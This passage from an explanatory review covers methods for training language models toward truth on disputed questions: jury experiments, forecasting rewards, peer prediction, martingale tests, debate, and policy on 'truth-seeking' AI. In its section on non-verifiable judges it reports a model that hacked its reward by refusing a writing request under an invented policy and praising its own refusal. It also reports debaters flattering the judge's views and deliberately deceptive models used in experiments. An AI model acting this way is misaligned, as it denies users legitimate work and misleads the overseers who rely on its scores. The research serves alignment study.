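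The AI juries had three or seven members. The researchers assigned each member a true or false belief, so that true beliefs had a majority of one in half of the juries and false beliefs did in the other half. When every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, no voting or discussion method improved accuracy significantly, and seven members did no better than three. This is partly a result of the design, because copies that mostly stick to their assigned beliefs will produce a wrong majority in about half of the juries at any jury size. The experiment shows how a shared bias affects a jury more than how common such biases are.

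Discussion among these copies led to conformity. In panels of three, judges who found themselves in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the majority. Requiring a unanimous verdict raised the minority's rate to 53.8% and lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. A lone judge with the true belief was also more likely to give in than a lone judge with the false one (25.8% compared with 17.7%), despite being more confident on average. Carro and colleagues note that this could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though they say the false belief may simply have taken hold more firmly.

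The pattern reversed when the researchers drew judges from five different models and gave them different demographic profiles. In these diverse panels, lone judges with a true belief gave in less often than those with a false one (18.7% versus 25.8%). Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. For panels of three, the benefit of diversity was smaller and not statistically significant.

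The models and the profiles changed at the same time, so it's unclear which helped. The researchers also didn't try voting with diverse panels, although voting had done better than consensus among copies, and diverse panels had done better in discussion. Voudouris, Witte and Akata are concerned with the worst case, in which a debater could deliberately steer towards claims that the jurors share a mistake about. Carro and colleagues' debaters defended the statements they were given, so the juries never faced a debater looking for such claims.

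## What can train a model towards the truth when there is no agreed answer?

The experiments on accuracy all scored judges against an answer that the researchers already had. Even the widely disputed COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used had an expert answer. Many questions that people ask an assistant have no such answer. There are four reasons for this, and "true" is the right standard in only some of these cases.

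### Four kinds of open question

Some claims can only be checked later. Next June, for example, anyone will be able to check a claim that a central bank will have cut interest rates by then. Truth is plainly the right standard for such claims, and the developer only has to wait to apply it.

Experts also disagree about factual questions that no scheduled event will settle, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates. These questions have true answers too, but the judge has no access to them. The judge can only check whether the model describes the evidence accurately and expresses no more confidence than the evidence supports.

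Other disputes are over definitions. Astronomers agree about Pluto's size and orbit, but whether it is a planet depends on what "planet" means. Under the definition the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006, it isn't one. A claim like this is true or false only under a particular definition, so a good answer says which one it uses.

The last kind of question without an agreed answer is a dispute over values, such as whether someone should break the law to keep a promise. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true, and those who believe they can be have no agreed way to check them. Factual claims in the argument, such as what the law says and who would be harmed, still need to be true. But a developer who rewards one verdict as true is training the model to favour a moral view.

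The answer to "Is artificial general intelligence a threat to humanity?" depends on a definition, a forecast, a dispute among experts and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Many real questions combine all four. A single reward for the whole answer doesn't show which parts the model handled well.

### Scoring forecasts once the event is known

For facts that will be settled later, a model can state a probability, p, and receive its reward when the outcome, y, is known (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't):

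reward = −(p − y)²

This is the negative of the Brier score from the COVID-19 experiment. If a model estimates that an event is 70% likely, its expected loss is 0.21 points for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so its best policy is to report its actual estimate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls a score with this property a proper scoring rule. As with other verifiable rewards, a persuasive tone does not improve the score.

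*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied this reward to a 14-billion-parameter model. According to a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one model of that size matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often events happened. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions generated from news articles. It became competitive with much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, and its calibration also improved on other kinds of question.

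A model trained to forecast events is rewarded only after the outcome is known, and each event has only one outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) deals with the delay by training on live questions day after day, and *AlphaBet* (2026) gets more training signal from each question by scoring forecasts made on several dates. Most developers would rather use past events, but the model may have read about those before this training began.

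Models can also drift towards predictions near 0% or 100% if training goes on too long. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. This is likely because a proper score rewards honest uncertainty only on average over many events. If training repeats the same few thousand questions, a model scores higher by memorising their outcomes.

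The larger limitation is that a model that forecasts well may be no better than others at anything else. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from Anthropic's programme for safety fellows, describes a model that forecast better after training with this reward and also became somewhat less inclined to avoid unwelcome conclusions. But across a range of prompts, forecasting accuracy did not correlate with accuracy at predicting which academic papers reviewers would accept. Forecast training therefore directly covers only the first of the four kinds of question and any expert dispute that somebody can turn into a prediction, such as one about the result of a planned trial.

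### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Peer prediction needs no outcome. It rewards one participant's answer for helping to predict another participant's answer, on the theory that two people who have both looked at the same thing will have something in common to report. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, developed for language models, a third model acts as the predictor. It estimates how likely the second answer is, first without seeing the first answer and then after reading it. The first participant's score is

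log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer)

Suppose two reviewers read the same study, and each calls it sound or flawed. Half of all studies are sound, and each reviewer forms the right impression 80% of the time, independently of the other. Their honest reports then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Before reading the first report, the predictor gives the second one a 50% chance of being "sound". After reading "sound", it raises this to 68%. Using logarithms to base 2, the first reviewer scores log₂(0.68/0.5), or about 0.44, if the reports match and log₂(0.32/0.5), or about −0.64, if they don't. If the second reviewer is honest, the first can expect:

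| First reviewer's policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report the honest impression | +0.10 |
| Always say "sound" | −0.10 |
| Report the opposite of the honest impression | −0.30 |

Honesty pays, although nobody has checked the study.

Suppose both reviewers stop reading and call a study sound whenever it comes from a famous university, and that half of the studies do. Their reports then always match, and once the predictor has learned this, each reviewer scores log₂(1/0.5) = 1, about ten times the reward for honest reading. A misconception that both reviewers have sincerely learned also raises their scores, because the shared error makes their answers more predictable.

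Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that honest answering is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. But the proof covers only participants who report their own answer or some distortion of it, not those who switch to an easier shared cue, such as the university's name. It also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related.

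A second theorem covers participants with different worldviews and requires a large, varied group. The size needed depends on how far people's beliefs can differ. For a yes-or-no question with fairly modest values for the other terms (both measures of disagreement set to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure), the formula gives about 1,300 participants and as many predictors. That many is enough for the proof, but a smaller group may be enough in practice.

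Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of the original model, one of them told to deceive, answer questions from 85 subjects, and used peer prediction to rank the answers. Training the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy. The model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters, but this training worked better than using rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the predictor's size. The researchers' explanation is that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the participants' answers, and a misleading answer does more damage to its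 predictions.

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive participants. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers scored higher when one of the four participants was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. Deception was less effective against a much smaller predictor, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. A developer would therefore have to choose the predictor carefully, and they suggest using questions with known answers to do this.

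That choice may carry over poorly to disputed questions. The correlation between a model's peer-prediction score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that people and models share fewer assumptions outside science. If so, the method is weakest on disputed questions, where developers most need it. On a question of values, it could at best reward participants for reporting their views sincerely, since the reports may have nothing else in common.

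### Testing whether a model changes its mind properly

Another approach examines how a model reasons instead of what it concludes. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim, and expects to be 80% sure after thinking about it, should already be more than 60% sure. A rational reasoner therefore can't predict from its current belief which way that belief will move next. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

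He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. They compare a model's belief at the start of its reasoning with its belief at the end, over many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

M can be calculated without knowing which claims are true, and for a rational reasoner it should be about zero. Suppose a model starts at 20% on one claim and ends at 15%, and starts at 80% on another and ends at 85%. The two changes differ by 0.10 and the two starting points by 0.60, so M is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. On two claims this could easily reflect good evidence, but a positive M over hundreds of claims suggests that the model's reasoning mostly strengthens what it already believed.

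The study measured M in six models, using GPT-4o to estimate the belief expressed at each stage of the reasoning. M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups where a model reasoned alone. It averaged 0.04 on forecasting questions, 0.09 on decisions about academic papers and 0.10 on questions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Telling models to think critically made almost no difference on average. Having a model debate a copy of itself didn't reliably remove the habit either. In those debates, M was not significantly different from zero on forecasts but was significantly positive in 11 of 18 set-ups on academic papers.

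In forecasting, models with an M further from zero also made worse predictions, which is some evidence that the test measures something useful. He et al. say they couldn't show the same link for academic papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

The test has a loophole when used as a reward. A model that never revises its beliefs has an M of exactly zero, whatever those beliefs are, and so does one that revises them at random. Training on M alone could produce either, and He and colleagues leave training to future work. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the loophole by rewarding a model for stating the correct probability, and *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a simulator that provides what the model ought to believe at each step. Both methods need an agreed standard for what the model should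 believe, which a real dispute lacks.

Consistency may be more useful for finding faults than for training. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* proposes measures for several failures, including confirmation bias, parroting common wisdom and hiding confusion. In about half of the tests, training a model on one measure left its results on another unchanged or made them worse, so improving on one measure doesn't show that a model has become more truth-seeking in general.

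### Judging answers that nobody can check

Developers can also ask an AI judge for an overall assessment, and some judges use debate to reach it. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) describes an essay-marking system in which an advocate and a sceptic argue about one quality of the essay before a third model gives the mark. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* compared about a dozen judge designs on difficult conceptual questions, and one based on debate stood out. After calibration on three examples, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.595, about as closely as the decisions of two committees that reviewed the same papers for a 2021 machine-learning conference. But the post warns that this agreement might not last once a model is being trained to raise its score.

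In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested what such training does when AI judges score answers without debate. They treated as the truth the scores from 0 to 9 that a large model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers to general requests, including ones for creative writing. They trained smaller judges to imitate these scores, trained other models to score well with the smaller judges, and then used the large model to score those models' answers.

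Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Every model trained with an immediate judge ended up hacking it, so that the small judge's scores rose almost to the maximum while the scores from the large model fell. Bigger judges only delayed this. Models trained with reasoning judges seemed to do much better, since the large model gave them high scores too.

Testing the judges before training would not have shown which one would lead to hacking. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model, an immediate judge with a written marking guide scored 89.7 and a reasoning judge scored 89.3. By the large model's standard, training with the immediate judge led to hacking, and training with the reasoning judge didn't appear to.

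When the researchers read the answers, they found that the best-performing model had refused a request for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. It cited an invented platform policy against writing text of any length, then added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. The large model continued to reward the trick even after they rewrote its judging instructions to warn about it. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public test of creative writing. The model that used it, a small Llama with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

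Training with the reasoning judges prevented one kind of hacking, but the model learned another that fooled both the standard judge and the judges imitating it. The experiment would have looked like a success if nobody had read the answers. An opposing critic might have helped, since it would only have had to point out that the essay was missing. Kenton and colleagues found that debate kept a model from filling its mathematical solutions with similar self-praise, and they expect debate to be needed for tasks that include value judgements. Neither team has tried debate training on value judgements.

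### Debates about moral dilemmas

An experiment with existing models gives some idea of what debaters might do. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and put each one to four models several times, in different words. They kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. Before a debate, each model read a description of the judge, written to suggest that the judge disagreed with the model, and then chose which side to defend.

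The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely abandoned their original view without a description of the judge. Having an opponent did not reliably prevent this sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when arguing alone, but the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected a debate. Letting debaters choose their sides, as the 2018 proposal does, could therefore produce two models competing to agree with the judge.

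The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned opinions. It found debaters more persuasive when they defended the view they had originally given. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge often already shared the debater's original view. The judge chose the same side of a given dilemma about 85% of the time, whoever was debating, and chatbots from different companies tend to have similar moral views.

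Two other results suggest that the verdicts depended on more than the merits of the arguments. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. When GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Because the questions have no answer key, the experiment can show that a judge is biased or inconsistent, but not which verdicts were wrong or whether debate made the judge more accurate.

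### Who sets the judge's standard?

If the judge's existing opinions decide most moral debates, whoever chooses or instructs the judge largely decides what the model learns. Some systems make this choice explicit. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the developer gives the adjudicator a system of logic and a system of ethics, with weights that add up to one. In most systems, the choice is implicit in a prompt or in the judge's earlier training.

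Governments and companies have begun to define the standard publicly, often calling it "truth-seeking". President Trump's executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI" set two conditions for language models that US federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" condition requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" condition requires it not to favour ideological dogmas, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one. The first condition suits disputes about facts quite well, but the second concerns values, and the order takes a position in that dispute by choosing an example of dogma from one side of politics.

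The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies mainly on documents from the seller, such as a model description and an acceptable use policy, and on a way for users to report bad answers. It doesn't set a truthfulness test that models must pass.

Elon Musk has long said that xAI aims to build a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. In practice, the company has used the phrase to mean a willingness to contradict respectable opinion. In July 2025, xAI's published instructions for its chatbot, Grok, included a line telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI soon removed the line. That month, users also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions. xAI acknowledged the problem and said it had changed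 the instructions. Consulting an owner's opinions gives a model a clear standard, but one based on agreement with the owner rather than truth.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of a narrower property, political even-handedness. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, uses about 500 prompts with different political slants and checks for faults such as one-sided coverage and the model presenting political opinions as its own. Anthropic's, from November 2025, sends a model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions and compares how fully it helps with each. Another Claude model graded the responses, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96% and GPT-5 scored 89%. The companies behind all three models have since released newer ones.

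These tests suit disputes over values, where a developer may want a model to treat both sides alike, but they can't measure truthfulness. If one request in a pair rests on a false claim about vaccines, a truthful model should treat the two requests differently, and it could get a lower even-handedness score for doing so. The federal order calls for both truth and neutrality but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

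### Must a debate have a winner?

One response to these difficulties is to let a debate end without a verdict. The adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* can rule that a criticism is valid, that the reply to it is valid, or that the point is unresolved. Forcing a verdict on a moral question trains the model to hold the judge's view. If the model reports the disagreement instead, readers can see what the disagreement depends on and decide for themselves. Apparent agreement can also hide an error, as it sometimes did in the experiments on disagreement resolution.

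But reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward even when a debate ends unresolved. If each side then gets 0.5, a debater who expects only a 30% chance of winning does better by confusing the issue until the judge gives up. If each side gets 0, no debater will admit that a question is open. Carro and colleagues add that developers can't simply leave out subjective questions, because poor rewards on them can encourage sycophancy and bias.

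Kenton and colleagues' method needs no special verdict for questions without an agreed answer, because a 4–4 split among the judge's eight votes gives each side 0.5. However, the split looks the same whether it comes from confusion about a fact or a conflict between two values, and only confusion about a fact is a reason to look for better evidence.

The two views are compatible if the reward depends on how well an answer describes the disagreement. Suppose 60% of a chosen group of people think that breaking a particular promise is wrong. If the Brier formula is applied to that share instead of a yes-or-no outcome, a model that predicts 60% loses nothing, while one that claims everybody agrees loses 0.16. In the doubly-efficient debate protocol, models already predict what share of raters would accept a judgement. A critic could attack the answer for leaving out a serious position or misreporting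 the evidence, and a judge could check those objections without deciding who is right about the promise. The developer would still have to choose the group, and a different group might give a different number.
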